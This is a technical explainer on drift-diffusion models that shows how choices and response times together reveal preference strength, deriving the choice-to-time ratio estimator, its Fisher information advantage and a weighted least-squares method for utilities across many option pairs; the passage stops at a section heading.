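# Inferring preferences from binary choices and response times with drift-diffusion models

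## Choices, response times and the drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model (DDM) is a mathematical model of how people choose between two options. In the model, noisy evidence builds up over time until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines both the option a person picks and how long they take. Psychologists developed the model to study memory and perception. Economists and machine-learning researchers now also use it to infer people's preferences from their recorded choices and response times.

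In one trial of a study of patience, a screen offers seven dollars today or ten dollars in thirty days. The person presses one of two keys, and the computer records the key and the time of the press. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) used data of this kind in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. Amasino and colleagues had collected the data from one hundred people, who each made about 141 choices between an immediate sum of money and ten dollars after a delay.

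The key press shows which option the person preferred on that trial, but not how strongly. Repeating the trial helps a little, because someone who is close to indifferent will sometimes switch. But once a preference is strong enough that the person picks the same option every time, further repetitions add almost nothing. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online retailer that shows a customer one product at a time to buy or skip. The probability of a skip is close to 1 for nearly every product, so the record of skips barely distinguishes a product the customer mildly dislikes from one the customer would never buy.

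Response times provide some of the information missing from binary choices, because close calls take longer. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, asked 42 university students and 164 online workers to pick the item they preferred from pairs of mathematicians, films, musicians and landmarks. The students chose Carl Gauss over Guillaume de l'Hôpital 89% of the time and took about two seconds on average. They split 59 to 41 between *Titanic* and *The Godfather* and took 4.5 seconds on average. Across the polls as a whole, mean response times were longer when the split was closer.

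In the same polls, the online workers, who were unsupervised, answered in 2.11 seconds on average, compared with 3.18 seconds for the students, and their choices were closer to random. Wang and Zaman attribute this to low engagement. A quick answer can therefore come from a strong preference or from a lack of care. A method that infers preferences from response times has to distinguish the two, and the DDM has a separate parameter for each.

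### How the model works

Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, an encyclopedia entry, compares the decision to a tug-of-war. The person keeps a running total of evidence, in which positive values favour the first option and negative values favour the second. The total starts at zero and after t seconds stands at

W(t) = v·t + B(t).

The first term is the drift, where v is the average rate at which evidence moves toward the first option. v is negative when the second option is better. The second term, B(t), is standard Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any interval of s seconds is normally distributed with mean zero and variance s, whatever the path did before. Without boundaries, the total after t seconds would have mean v·t and standard deviation √t. The drift therefore grows faster than the noise, which is why waiting makes a decision more reliable.

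The decision ends when W first reaches +b or −b, and the time this takes is the decision time T. The person chooses the first option if W reaches +b and the second if it reaches −b, and the choice variable z is +1 or −1 accordingly. The boundary b measures caution, since a larger b requires more net evidence before the person acts. A recorded response time also includes non-decision time, spent reading the screen and pressing the key, which the basic model sets to zero.

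Fixing the noise at one unit is a convention. Evidence has no natural unit, so multiplying the noise, the drift and the boundary by the same constant changes nothing observable. *Testing the drift-diffusion model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2020) sets the noise to 1 without loss of generality. *Measuring utility with diffusion models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, 2023) sets it to √2, so its formulas for the same model lack a factor of 2 that appears below. With unit noise, evidence is measured in square roots of seconds, so b² is measured in seconds.

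Three closed-form results follow from this setup. The probability that the person chooses the first option is

P(z = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)).

The mean choice, which is the share of first-option choices minus the share of second-option choices, is

E[z] = tanh(bv),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero at zero. The mean decision time is

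E[T] = b·tanh(bv) / v,

and at v = 0, where this expression divides zero by zero, its value is b².

The table works these formulas out for two levels of caution, with times in seconds.

| Drift v | Share choosing first option (b = 1) | Mean time (b = 1) | Share choosing first option (b = 2) | Mean time (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 88% | 3.05 |
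| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 99.97% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | over 99.99% | 0.50 |

Raising the drift makes decisions faster and more consistent. Raising the boundary makes them more consistent but slower, which is the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Mean time is longest at indifference. The last two rows show the retailer's difficulty. With b = 1, doubling the drift from 2 to 4 changes the choice share by less than two percentage points, which an analyst would need many repetitions to notice, but it cuts the mean time by about half.

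### Why choice and time are independent

For a given drift and boundary, the option a person chooses is independent of how long they take to decide. For example, a person choosing between the same two options is equally likely to pick the first whether they take one second or four.

The reason is easiest to see by starting from zero drift. Every path that reaches +b at some moment then has a mirror image that reaches −b at the same moment, and the two are equally likely. The choice is a fair coin toss whatever the decision time. Write φ(t) for the probability density of the decision time in this case. Now add a drift v. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about Brownian motion, gives the factor by which the drift changes the likelihood of a path that stops at level W after time t: it is exp(vW − v²t/2). Every path in the model stops at +b or −b, so W equals bz, and the joint density of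 choice and time is

½ · exp(bvz − v²t/2) · φ(t).

This is a function of z multiplied by a function of t, so z and t are independent. The drift makes each path to +b exp(2bv) times as likely as its mirror image, regardless of how long the path is.

The three formulas follow from the same expression. The odds of choosing the first option are exp(2bv) to 1, which gives the choice probability and then the mean choice. To find the mean time, Echenique and colleagues first compute the average of exp(−αT), which is cosh(bv) / cosh(b√(v² + 2α)), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The mean time is the negative of this function's slope at α = 0, which equals b·tanh(bv)/v.

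In a task with a right answer, the basic DDM implies that errors take just as long as correct responses. This independence of choice and response time surprises people because they naturally assume that a fast decision had overwhelming evidence behind it. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, a review of the model and its data, call the prediction of equal times "almost always contradicted by data". Errors tend to be slower than correct responses when the instructions stress accuracy or the task is hard, and faster when the instructions stress speed or the task is easy.

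The result holds for one drift at a time, which explains part of the conflict. Suppose b = 1 and an experimenter mixes trials with drift 2 and trials with drift 0.5. The trials with drift 2 are 98% correct and take 0.48 seconds on average, while those with drift 0.5 are 73% correct and take 0.92 seconds. Quick responses in the pooled data come mostly from the easier, drift-2 trials, so they are more accurate, even though speed and accuracy are unrelated among trials with the same drift. Psychologists explain slow errors by letting the drift vary from trial to trial, and they can explain fast errors with a random starting point.

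The constant boundary may also explain some of the conflict. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, model a person who initially does not know the utility of either option and loses a constant amount of utility per unit of time spent learning about them. When this person stops optimally, quick choices are more likely to be correct, which matches the observed relation between time and choice better than the classical DDM does. So independence holds exactly in the simplest model but at best approximately for real people. It is also harder to check for preferences, because researchers cannot tell which choices were errors. They can only compare the response times of a person's usual and unusual choices for the same pair.

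### What remains when the times are discarded

Without response times, an analyst can use only the first formula, P(z = +1) = 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)). If the drift is the difference in value between the two options, this is what economists call the logit model, which they have estimated from choice data since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. In that model, each item has a score, and the probability that one item beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. The DDM produces the same probabilities when each score is 2b times the item's utility.

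The DDM therefore extends standard practice by adding a prediction about response times while keeping the same form for the choice probabilities. Its link to standard choice models also matters in machine learning, because developers of large language models commonly fit a Bradley–Terry model to human judgements about which of two answers is better, then use the fitted scores as the reward when training the language model. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) start from this observation in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* and propose recording how long each judgement takes. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how to train such reward models with less data, also cites the DDM to justify using response times as a proxy for the strength of a preference.

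As the table shows, deleting response times can make people with different preferences indistinguishable. A person with boundary b = 1 and drift v = 1 chooses the first option 88% of the time, and so does a person with b = 2 and v = 0.5, because the choice probability depends only on the product of boundary and drift. The first person's preference is twice as strong, and they are half as cautious. Their mean decision times are 0.76 and 3.05 seconds, a fourfold difference.

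### From measured stimuli to unknown utilities

The mathematics behind the DDM is older than its use in psychology. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald introduced the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for deciding between two hypotheses by collecting noisy observations until the evidence for one of them passes a threshold. For a given accuracy, the rule minimises the average time to a decision, and under suitable assumptions the DDM does too. During the 1960s psychologists began to describe human choices as random walks between two thresholds.

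*A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (Ratcliff, 1978) established the continuous version in cognitive psychology. The theory concerns experiments in which a person studies a list of words and then says whether a test word was on it. Ratcliff assumed that the person compares the test word with the items in memory in parallel, and that each comparison is a diffusion process with one boundary for a match and another for a non-match. The drift of each comparison equals the "relatedness" of the test word to the item in memory. Relatedness cannot be measured directly, so Ratcliff estimated it from the data. He also let it vary between items, which allowed the model to produce slow errors.

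The drift is easier to determine in perceptual tasks, where the experimenter controls the strength of the stimulus. In *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) studied a task in which an observer watches a cloud of moving dots and reports whether the motion is to the left or to the right. A fraction of the dots move together and the rest move at random. The experimenter sets that fraction, so the stimulus strength, x, is known on every trial. Palmer and colleagues assumed that the drift is proportional to it, v = kx, which leaves the sensitivity k as the only unknown in the drift. They obtained the same logistic curve for accuracy and the same hyperbolic tangent for mean time as above, with a constant added to the mean time for non-decision time. In data from two monkeys that had performed this task, accuracy rose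 from chance when no dots moved together to nearly perfect when all of them did, and response times were longest when none did, as the formulas require. Other recordings from monkeys, which Krajbich reviews, showed that activity in eye-movement neurons rose at a rate proportional to the fraction of dots moving together and reached a constant level just before the response.

The model reached the study of preferences in the 1990s with decision field theory, a related account of choice by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend. When a person chooses between two snacks, the usual assumption is that the drift equals the difference in their utilities:

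v = u(x) − u(y).

The same formulas apply to preferences, but researchers cannot set the utility of a snack the way they can set the motion of dots. They often ask people to rate the items beforehand and use the difference in ratings as the drift. This requires an extra task and assumes that ratings measure the same thing as choices do. Another option is to assume a particular formula for utility, which may be wrong. Berlinghieri and colleagues argue for estimating utilities from the choices and response times themselves, and the methods of Echenique, Fallah and Jordan rest on the same idea.

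Data can contradict the assumption that drift is a difference in utility, because the assumption requires drifts to add up. If the drift is 1 for coffee over tea and 0.5 for tea over water, it must be 1.5 for coffee over water. Drifts that add up in this way determine utilities up to an additive constant, since adding the same amount to every utility leaves the differences unchanged. Otherwise, no utility function can reproduce the drifts, and the person does not fit this version of the model.

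Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to single-stage decisions that take no more than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. The students took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, well above that limit, and a person who works out an interest rate before choosing between seven dollars and ten probably goes through several stages. Using the DDM for preferences therefore needs support from preference data, because its record in perception is not enough.

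### The inference problem

The task can now be stated exactly. Each trial i shows two options, x and y, which the analyst describes by lists of features. The analyst records the choice z and the response time t. The drift depends on the features through an unknown list of weights w, the preference parameter, and in the simplest case the dependence is linear:

v = (x − y)·w.

The problem is to recover w from n records of the form (x, y, z, t).

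In the money experiment, each option has two features, an amount and a delay. Seven dollars today is (7, 0) and ten dollars in thirty days is (10, 30). Suppose a person's true weights are 0.5 per dollar and −0.04 per day. The difference between the options is (−3, −30), so the drift is −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3, which slightly favors waiting. With b = 1, this person takes the seven dollars 35% of the time and needs 0.97 seconds on average to choose. If the immediate offer rises to nine dollars, the drift becomes 0.7, and the person takes the immediate offer 80% of the time and needs 0.86 seconds on average. The ratio of the two weights gives the price of waiting, which is eight cents per day for this person, so $7.60 today is worth the same as ten dollars in thirty days.

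The analyst observes only one key press and one time per trial, not these drifts, weights or averages, and both observations are very noisy. At indifference with b = 1, the decision time has a mean of one second and a standard deviation of about 0.8 seconds, so a single slow response is weak evidence that the person was nearly indifferent. The analyst has to combine many trials, usually with many different pairs and an unknown boundary.

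One way to estimate the weights is maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the recorded choices and times most probable. Researchers have long fitted diffusion models this way or with hierarchical Bayesian methods, but *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* describes the usual procedures as too slow for systems that must learn while a user is still answering. The closed forms suggest a faster method. The factor tanh(bv) appears in both the mean choice and the mean decision time, so dividing the first by the second cancels it.

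## Why mean choice divided by mean response time gives the drift

Suppose a person chooses between the same two options many times, with the same drift v and boundary b on every trial and no non-decision time. Dividing the formula for the mean choice by the formula for the mean decision time gives

E[z] / E[T] = tanh(bv) / (b·tanh(bv)/v) = v/b.

At v = 0 the mean choice is zero and the mean time is b², so the ratio is zero, which again equals v/b. The choice-to-time ratio is therefore the drift divided by the boundary. An analyst who knows b multiplies the ratio by b to get the drift. An analyst who does not know b still learns the drift up to a positive factor, which is enough to tell which option the person prefers. (A later section deals with recovering v and b separately.)

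For example, let b = 1.5 and v = 0.8, so that bv = 1.2. The person chooses the first option 91.7% of the time and the second 8.3% of the time, so the mean choice is 0.834. The mean decision time is 1.5 × 0.834 / 0.8 = 1.563 seconds. The ratio is 0.834 / 1.563 = 0.533, which equals 0.8 / 1.5. It is measured in choices per second, so first-option choices outnumber second-option choices by about half a choice for every second spent deciding.

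Later researchers usually credit the two formulas to Palmer and colleagues, who set them out in the appendix to their study of moving dots and traced parts of them to older textbooks. The appendix also contains the identity, arranged to give the mean decision time as (b/v)·(2P − 1), where P is the probability of choosing the first option and 2P − 1 is the mean choice. Palmer and colleagues wanted to predict the time, but researchers who study preferences solve the same equation for the drift, v. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, set b = 1, so the ratio is the difference in reward between the two options.

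### The evidence at the moment of choice

Dividing the two formulas proves the identity but doesn't explain why the factor tanh(bv) appears in both. A second derivation explains this without using either formula. It starts by writing W(T), the evidence at the moment of choice, in two ways.

Every decision ends with the evidence at +b or −b, so

W(T) = b·z.

The evidence is also the drift multiplied by the elapsed time, plus noise:

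W(T) = v·T + B(T).

Setting the two equal and taking averages gives

b·E[z] = v·E[T] + E[B(T)].

If the noise at the moment of choice averages zero, the last term disappears and b·E[z] = v·E[T]. Dividing both sides by b·E[T] gives E[z]/E[T] = v/b.

The two sides match in the example. In 1,000 trials with b = 1.5 and v = 0.8, the person chooses the first option about 917 times and the second about 83 times, a surplus of 834. Each surplus choice represents 1.5 units of evidence, for a total of 1,251. The 1,000 decisions take about 1,563 seconds, and evidence arrives at an average of 0.8 units per second, for a total of 1,250, which differs from 1,251 only because of rounding.

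It is not obvious that the noise averages zero at the time of choice, T. At a fixed time, such as two seconds after the start, B(t) has mean zero by definition. But T depends partly on the noise, because the person stops when the evidence hits a boundary. In the example, a first-option choice after half a second requires noise of 1.5 − 0.4 = +1.1, while a first-option choice after four seconds requires noise of 1.5 − 3.2 = −1.7. The noise is therefore positive for quick choices of the better option and negative for slow ones. It is always negative for choices of the second option.

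These contributions cancel on average because, by Wald's identity, the mean of B(T) is zero whenever T is a stopping time with a finite mean. A stopping time is a moment fixed by a rule that uses only the path so far. The identity is a case of the optional stopping theorem, which implies that a gambler in a fair game cannot expect to profit from any quitting rule that meets certain conditions.

The University of Chicago's *Lecture 24*, a set of slides on Brownian motion, gives two examples where the identity fails. In one, T is the time when driftless Brownian motion first reaches +1, with no lower boundary. The path always reaches +1 eventually, so the mean of B(T) is 1, not zero. A person with only this boundary would always choose the first option, even at zero drift. T is a valid stopping time, but its mean is infinite. In the other example, T is the time when the path reaches its highest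 point during the first second. This T is at most one second, but it is not a stopping time, because nobody can recognise the highest point without seeing the rest of the path.

The DDM's two boundaries are enough for Wald's identity to hold at T. T has no upper limit, because the evidence can stay between the boundaries for any length of time. Lecture 24 handles this in the driftless case by stopping the clock at T or at n seconds, whichever comes first, and the same method works with a drift. The shortened time cannot exceed n, so Wald's identity applies, and the mean evidence at that time equals v times the mean shortened time. The evidence is still between −b and +b, inclusive, so its mean is at most b in absolute value. The mean shortened time is therefore at most b/|v| for every n, and so the mean of T is also at most b/|v|. As n grows, the mean evidence approaches b·E[z] and the mean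 shortened time approaches E[T], so b·E[z] = v·E[T].

At v = 0 the identity gives only E[z] = 0 and doesn't determine the mean time. A companion result, also due to Wald, is that the mean of B(T)² equals the mean of T. With no drift, the evidence equals B(T), and its square at the moment of choice is always b², so the mean time is b². The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Lecture 23* proves more generally that driftless Brownian motion reaches one of two boundaries, at distances a and b from zero, in a·b seconds on average.

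With a nonzero drift v and unequal boundaries at +A and −B, only the first line of the argument changes. The mean evidence at the moment of choice becomes A·P − B·(1 − P), and dividing it by v gives the mean time. Palmer and colleagues also give this formula, before they assume equal boundaries.

In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique and colleagues present the ratio as a consequence of the independence of choice and decision time. The stopped-evidence argument assumes only that evidence starts at zero, drifts at a constant average rate, and ends at the same distance from zero on either side. It does not require independence or use the distribution of decision times. The ratio can therefore still give the drift in models where choice and decision time are dependent and the distribution of times is more complicated.

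### Averaging before dividing

Computing z/t separately for each trial and then averaging the results gives a different and wrong answer. Suppose a person chooses the first option twice, once after 0.5 seconds and once after 2.5 seconds. Two choices in three seconds is 0.67 choices per second, but the separate ratios are 2 and 0.4, which average 1.2. The quick trial dominates this average because its choice is divided by a smaller number.

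Averaging z/T over more trials does not remove the bias. For a given drift and boundary, the choice z and the response time T are independent, so the mean of z/T equals the mean of z times the mean of 1/T. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of 1/T is always greater than 1 divided by the mean of T. The average of the ratios therefore converges to a value that overstates the strength of the preference.

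The size of the error follows from the previous section's formula for the average of exp(−αT), which is cosh(bv) / cosh(b√(v² + 2α)). Integrating exp(−αT) over all positive α gives 1/T, so integrating the formula gives the mean of 1/T. The average of ratios is 83% too high when the person is close to indifferent, 63% too high at bv = 1.2, and 33% too high at bv = 3. With b = 1.5 and v = 0.8, the average of ratios is 0.871 instead of 0.533, and multiplying by b gives a drift of 1.31 instead of 0.8.

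Trials can be scored correctly one at a time, but not with b·z/t. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique and colleagues prove that, for a given boundary, only one smooth weight w(t) makes the average of z·w(T) equal the drift, whatever the drift is. They express this weight as a ratio of two infinite series. For quick responses, it is close to b/t − 1/b. For slow responses, it falls towards zero much faster than b/t does.

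The table evaluates both weights for b = 1, with times in seconds.

| Decision time | Naive weight b/t | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

The correct weight for a two-second choice is almost zero, while the naive weight is one half. The correct weight is useful when every trial comes from a different person, which a later section covers. For one person and one pair, dividing the totals is simpler and does not require knowing b in advance.

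Discarding slow trials, a common way of cleaning response-time data, also biases the ratio upward. In the example with b = 1.5 and v = 0.8, about 11% of decisions take longer than three seconds. If the analyst removes them, the mean choice stays at 0.834 because choice and time are independent, but the mean time drops from 1.56 to 1.25 seconds. The ratio therefore rises from 0.533 to 0.666, an error of 25%. Removing slow responses is right if the person had looked away from the screen, but the identity holds only when the means include all the responses that came from the decision process.

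### The maximum-likelihood estimate

So far the ratio involves true averages, which an analyst never has. Replacing them with averages from n trials gives the estimate

v̂ = b·(z₁ + … + zₙ) / (t₁ + … + tₙ).

This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the drift when b is known. The joint density of one choice and its time, from the previous section, is ½·exp(bvz − v²t/2)·φ(t), where φ is the density of the decision time at zero drift. Trials are independent, so the likelihood of the whole record is the product of n such terms. Write Σz for the sum of the choices and Σt for the sum of the times. The logarithm of the likelihood is

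b·v·Σz − v²·Σt/2 + a constant.

The constant contains the φ terms, which depend on b but not on v. As a function of v, the expression is a parabola that opens downward. Its slope is b·Σz − v·Σt, so its only peak is at v = b·Σz/Σt.

For any value of b, the best-fitting drift is b·Σz/Σt. The maximum-likelihood estimate of v/b is therefore Σz/Σt, whether or not b is known.

The estimate uses only the surplus of first-option choices and the total time. If a person chooses the first option 17 times and the second 3 times in 30 seconds, the estimate is the same whether the three second-option choices were the fastest responses or the slowest. Within the model, the timing of those three choices carries no information about the drift.

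Echenique and colleagues derive the same estimate differently in *A General Framework*. They start with the expression t·x²/2 − z·x, which is smallest at x = z/t. Minimising its sum over trials gives x = Σz/Σt. With x = v/b, the sum is the negative log-likelihood divided by b², apart from the constant, so minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood. Their version has the advantage of assuming nothing about the distribution of the times, only that the ratio of the two averages has the right form.

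The estimate has a small upward bias in finite samples, for the same reason that the average of ratios has a large one. Near indifference, the variance of the decision time is 2b⁴/3 (from Palmer and colleagues' appendix), so the bias with n trials is roughly 2/(3n) of the drift, or about 3% with 20 trials. Averaging z/t means estimating the drift separately from each trial. Each estimate has the full bias of a one-trial sample, and averaging them does not remove it.

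#### When every choice agrees

The ratio estimate differs most from a choice-only estimate when a person always picks the same option. Suppose someone picks the first option in all 20 choices. For a single pair, the logit estimate of 2bv is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the observed share of first-option choices. Here p = 1, so the estimate is infinite, because a larger drift always makes 20 identical choices slightly more probable.

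The estimate that uses response times is 20b/Σt, which is always finite. With b = 1, it is 2 if the 20 choices took ten seconds in total and 4 if they took five. The choices are the same in both cases, so the estimates differ only because of the response times.

Unanimous records are common when the drift is high. With b = 1, a person with a drift of 1 chooses the first option every time in 8% of 20-trial records. This rises to 70% at a drift of 2 and 95% at a drift of 3. Analysts can force a finite logit estimate by penalizing large values, but when choices are unanimous, the size of the penalty determines the estimate.

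### What response times add

Fisher information measures how much we can learn about a parameter from the data. It is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the true value, so a sharper peak means more information. With many trials, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately 1/(nI), where n is the number of trials and I is the information per trial.

With times, the slope of the log-likelihood is b·Σz − v·Σt, which falls by Σt for every unit increase in v. Each trial therefore contributes curvature equal to its decision time, and the information per trial is

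E[T] = b·tanh(bv)/v.

Observing Brownian motion with unit noise for t seconds gives an estimate of its drift with variance 1/t, so the information about the drift in one trial equals the average length of a trial in seconds. The likelihood of a path depends on the drift only through the path's final level and length. If b is known, the choice and response time give both, so an analyst who sees only these has as much information about the drift as one who sees a complete recording of the evidence.

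The standard error of the estimate is therefore about 1 divided by the square root of the total decision time. In the example of 20 unanimous choices in ten seconds with b = 1, the estimated drift is 2, with a standard error of about 0.32.

Without times, the information per trial is

b²·sech²(bv),

where sech is 1 divided by cosh. This is b² times the variance of the choice, which is close to zero when the person nearly always picks the same option. Dividing the information with times by the information without them gives

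sinh(2bv) / (2bv),

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially for large values. This quotient is the number of choice-only trials that yield as much information as one trial with its time.

Because choice and response time are independent, the total information is the sum of the information in the choices and in the times. The table shows each part in multiples of b².

| bv | Share choosing first option | From choices | Added by times | Total | Quotient |
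|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.786 | 0.138 | 0.924 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.762 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.071 | 0.411 | 0.482 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.010 | 0.322 | 0.332 | 33.6 |

When a person is indifferent between the options (v = 0), response times add no information about the drift to what choices provide. The distribution of the decision time depends on v only through v², because a drift of +0.1 speeds up decisions exactly as much as a drift of −0.1, so times cannot be used to tell which option the person prefers. Times also barely change when the drift moves slightly away from zero, since the square of a small number is much smaller still. Choices are most sensitive to the drift at zero. With b = 1, a drift of 0.1 raises the mean choice from 0 to 0.1 but shortens the mean time by only about 0.3%.

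Response times add more information when preferences are strong. At bv = 3, the person deviates from their usual choice about once in 400 trials, so an analyst using only choices must rely on these rare exceptions to estimate the drift. But every trial has a response time, and the mean response time keeps falling as the drift rises. At bv = 3, 100 trials with response times are therefore as informative as about 3,360 without them. In the running example, where bv = 1.2, 100 trials with response times are as informative as about 228 without them, and the standard error of the drift after 100 trials is 0.08 with response times and 0.12 without.

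Sawarni and colleagues prove a corresponding result for rewards that are linear in the features of the options. The variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the true parameter, while the variance of their estimate with response times grows linearly. The formulas for a single pair show why, since the variance per trial is cosh²(bv)/b² without response times and v/(b·tanh(bv)) with them.

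*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* compares the same two quantities, the mean decision time and b² times the variance of the choice, but for many pairs at once. Its theoretical bound gives every pair the weight of the fastest pair in the data, so it does not rule out that using response times makes the estimate worse when preferences are weak. For a single pair with known b, the first quantity divided by the second is exactly sinh(2bv)/(2bv), which is never below 1, so using response times cannot make the estimate worse.

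For a single pair, the paper also gives a finite-sample guarantee that the probability of Σz/Σt missing v/b by more than a small fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of trials. This guarantee is very conservative. In the running example, it requires about 4,200 trials to ensure that the ratio is within 0.1 of its true value with 95% probability, while the approximation based on Fisher information suggests that about 110 are enough.

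Researchers measured the information in response times before the recent work on preferences. *Using reaction times and binary responses to estimate psychophysical performance* (2014) extends Palmer and colleagues' model to an experiment in which observers judged which of two pictures of a face looked wider. Parameter estimates from choices alone were similar to those from response times alone, as they should be if one drift governs both. The article also combines the two sources by adding their log-likelihoods, but it dismisses the combined results on the grounds that the required independence is implausible. Adding the log-likelihoods is correct under the basic DDM, but caution is reasonable for human data.

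The gain for strong preferences also depends heavily on the response times being right, since they supply 97% of the information at bv = 3. If a person answers slowly because of a distraction, the delay lowers the estimated strength of their preference, and the choices are too uniform to correct the error.

Response times also change which questions are worth asking. With choices alone, an analyst learns most from pairs that are nearly tied, but these take the longest to answer, and the analyst does not know beforehand which pairs they are. With response times, the information about the drift per trial equals the mean decision time, so each second of deciding yields the same amount at any strength of preference. With choices alone, a second yields that amount only at indifference, and about 3% of it at bv = 3.

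## Estimating a utility function from many pairs of options

The estimate Σz/Σt needs many trials with the same pair, and most datasets have few trials per pair. In the money experiment, the offers change from trial to trial. Sawarni and colleagues point out that developers of large generative models collect judgements on outputs from a broad distribution, so the same two outputs seldom come up twice. With only one trial for a pair, the estimate reduces to z/t, and averages of z/t overstate the strength of a preference by up to 83%.

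A model of utility lets the analyst pool trials with different pairs. For any values of its parameters, the model predicts a choice-to-time ratio g for each pair. In the DDM, g is the modelled drift divided by the boundary. Echenique and colleagues choose the parameters that minimise the average, over all trials, of the loss

(t/2)·g² − z·g.

If every trial shows the same pair, g is a single number and the minimum is at Σz/Σt, as before. But g can also differ from trial to trial, so no pair has to appear twice.

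Adding z²/(2t), which does not depend on g, turns the loss into (t/2)·(g − z/t)². Minimising the loss therefore fits g to the single-trial ratios z/t by least squares, weighted by response time. The weights remove the bias because a quick response produces a large z/t but gets a small weight.

Minimizing the more obvious squared error, (z − t·g)², gives a biased estimate. For a single pair, the minimum is at the mean of z·t divided by the mean of t². Because choice and time are independent in the DDM, this equals the true ratio multiplied by E[t]²/E[t²]. That factor is 0.6 near indifference, so the estimate is 40% too small however many trials there are.

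### Why the loss finds the true ratio

Take one pair with true mean time m and true choice-to-time ratio r. The mean choice is m·r, by the definition of the ratio. The expected loss for this pair is therefore

(m/2)·g² − m·r·g = (m/2)·(g − r)² − m·r²/2.

The last term does not depend on g. Averaged over all pairs, the expected loss exceeds its lowest possible value by

½ · average of m·(g − r)².

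This excess is never negative, and it is zero only when g equals r for essentially every pair in the data. If some parameter value makes g equal r for every pair, it minimises the expected loss. The next section covers when it is the only minimiser. The proof requires no assumptions about the distribution of times or the independence of choice and time. The analyst uses the DDM only to set g = v/b.

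If the model is wrong and no parameter value gives the right ratios, the same formula shows where the estimate converges as the data grow. It converges to the parameter value that minimizes the squared error in the ratios, with each pair weighted by its mean response time. Pairs of options with similar utilities get more weight because people take longer to choose between them.

For example, let b = 1, and suppose half the pairs have options one dollar apart and a true drift of 0.5, while the other half have options two dollars apart and a true drift of 3. An analyst wrongly assumes that drift is proportional to the difference in dollars. The one-dollar pairs imply a drift of 0.5 per dollar, and the two-dollar pairs imply 1.5. An unweighted least-squares fit to the true ratios gives 1.30. The quadratic loss gives 1.09, because the one-dollar pairs have a mean response time of 0.92 seconds,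 compared with 0.33 for the two-dollar pairs, and so get nearly three times the weight. Logistic regression on the choices alone gives 0.76.

These gaps do not shrink with more data. In a large dataset, a clear difference between the choice-only estimate and the estimate with response times therefore suggests that the utility function or the DDM is wrong. The difference alone does not show that response times improved the estimate.

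### Linear drift

From here on, x stands for the difference between the two options' features, first minus second. With linear drift, v = x·w, so the modelled ratio is g = x·u, where u = w/b. The loss is then a quadratic function of u, and setting its slope to zero gives a set of linear equations, the normal equations:

(Σ t·xx′)·u = Σ z·x.

Here xx′ is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the product of features j and k. With a single feature that always equals 1, the equations reduce to u = Σz/Σt.

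Four trials with two features show how this works.

| Trial | x | z | t (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | +1 | 1.5 |

The first feature appears in trials 1, 2 and 4, which last 3 seconds in total. The second appears in trials 3 and 4, which last 3.5 seconds. Both appear in trial 4, which lasts 1.5 seconds. On the right-hand side, the choices add up to 3 for the first feature and to −1 + 1 = 0 for the second. The equations are

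3·u₁ + 1.5·u₂ = 3
1.5·u₁ + 3.5·u₂ = 0,

and the solution is u = (1.27, −0.55). The person likes the first feature and dislikes the second about 43% as strongly.

The fitted ratios are 1.27 for the pair in trials 1 and 2, −0.55 for trial 3 and 0.73 for trial 4, compared with observed ratios of 1.33, −0.50 and 0.67. A model with two weights cannot match all three observed ratios, so the normal equations balance the errors. Over the 3 seconds of trials with the first feature, the model predicts a surplus of 1.5 × 1.27 + 1.5 × 0.73 = 3 first-option choices, which is the actual surplus.

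Logistic regression has no finite solution for these four trials, because any weights with a positive first entry and a smaller negative second entry predict all four choices correctly, and scaling them up always makes the choices more probable. With response times, the estimate is finite but imprecise. If b = 1, the inverse of the matrix Σ t·xx′ gives standard errors of about 0.65 and 0.60.

The analyst can solve the equations without knowing b. The result is w/b, which has the same signs and the same trade-offs between features as w. In the money experiment, the price of waiting is the ratio of two weights, so b cancels. The method also takes little computation, because the analyst keeps one running matrix and vector, updates both after each trial, and does not need to revisit old data.

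### The same estimate from maximum likelihood

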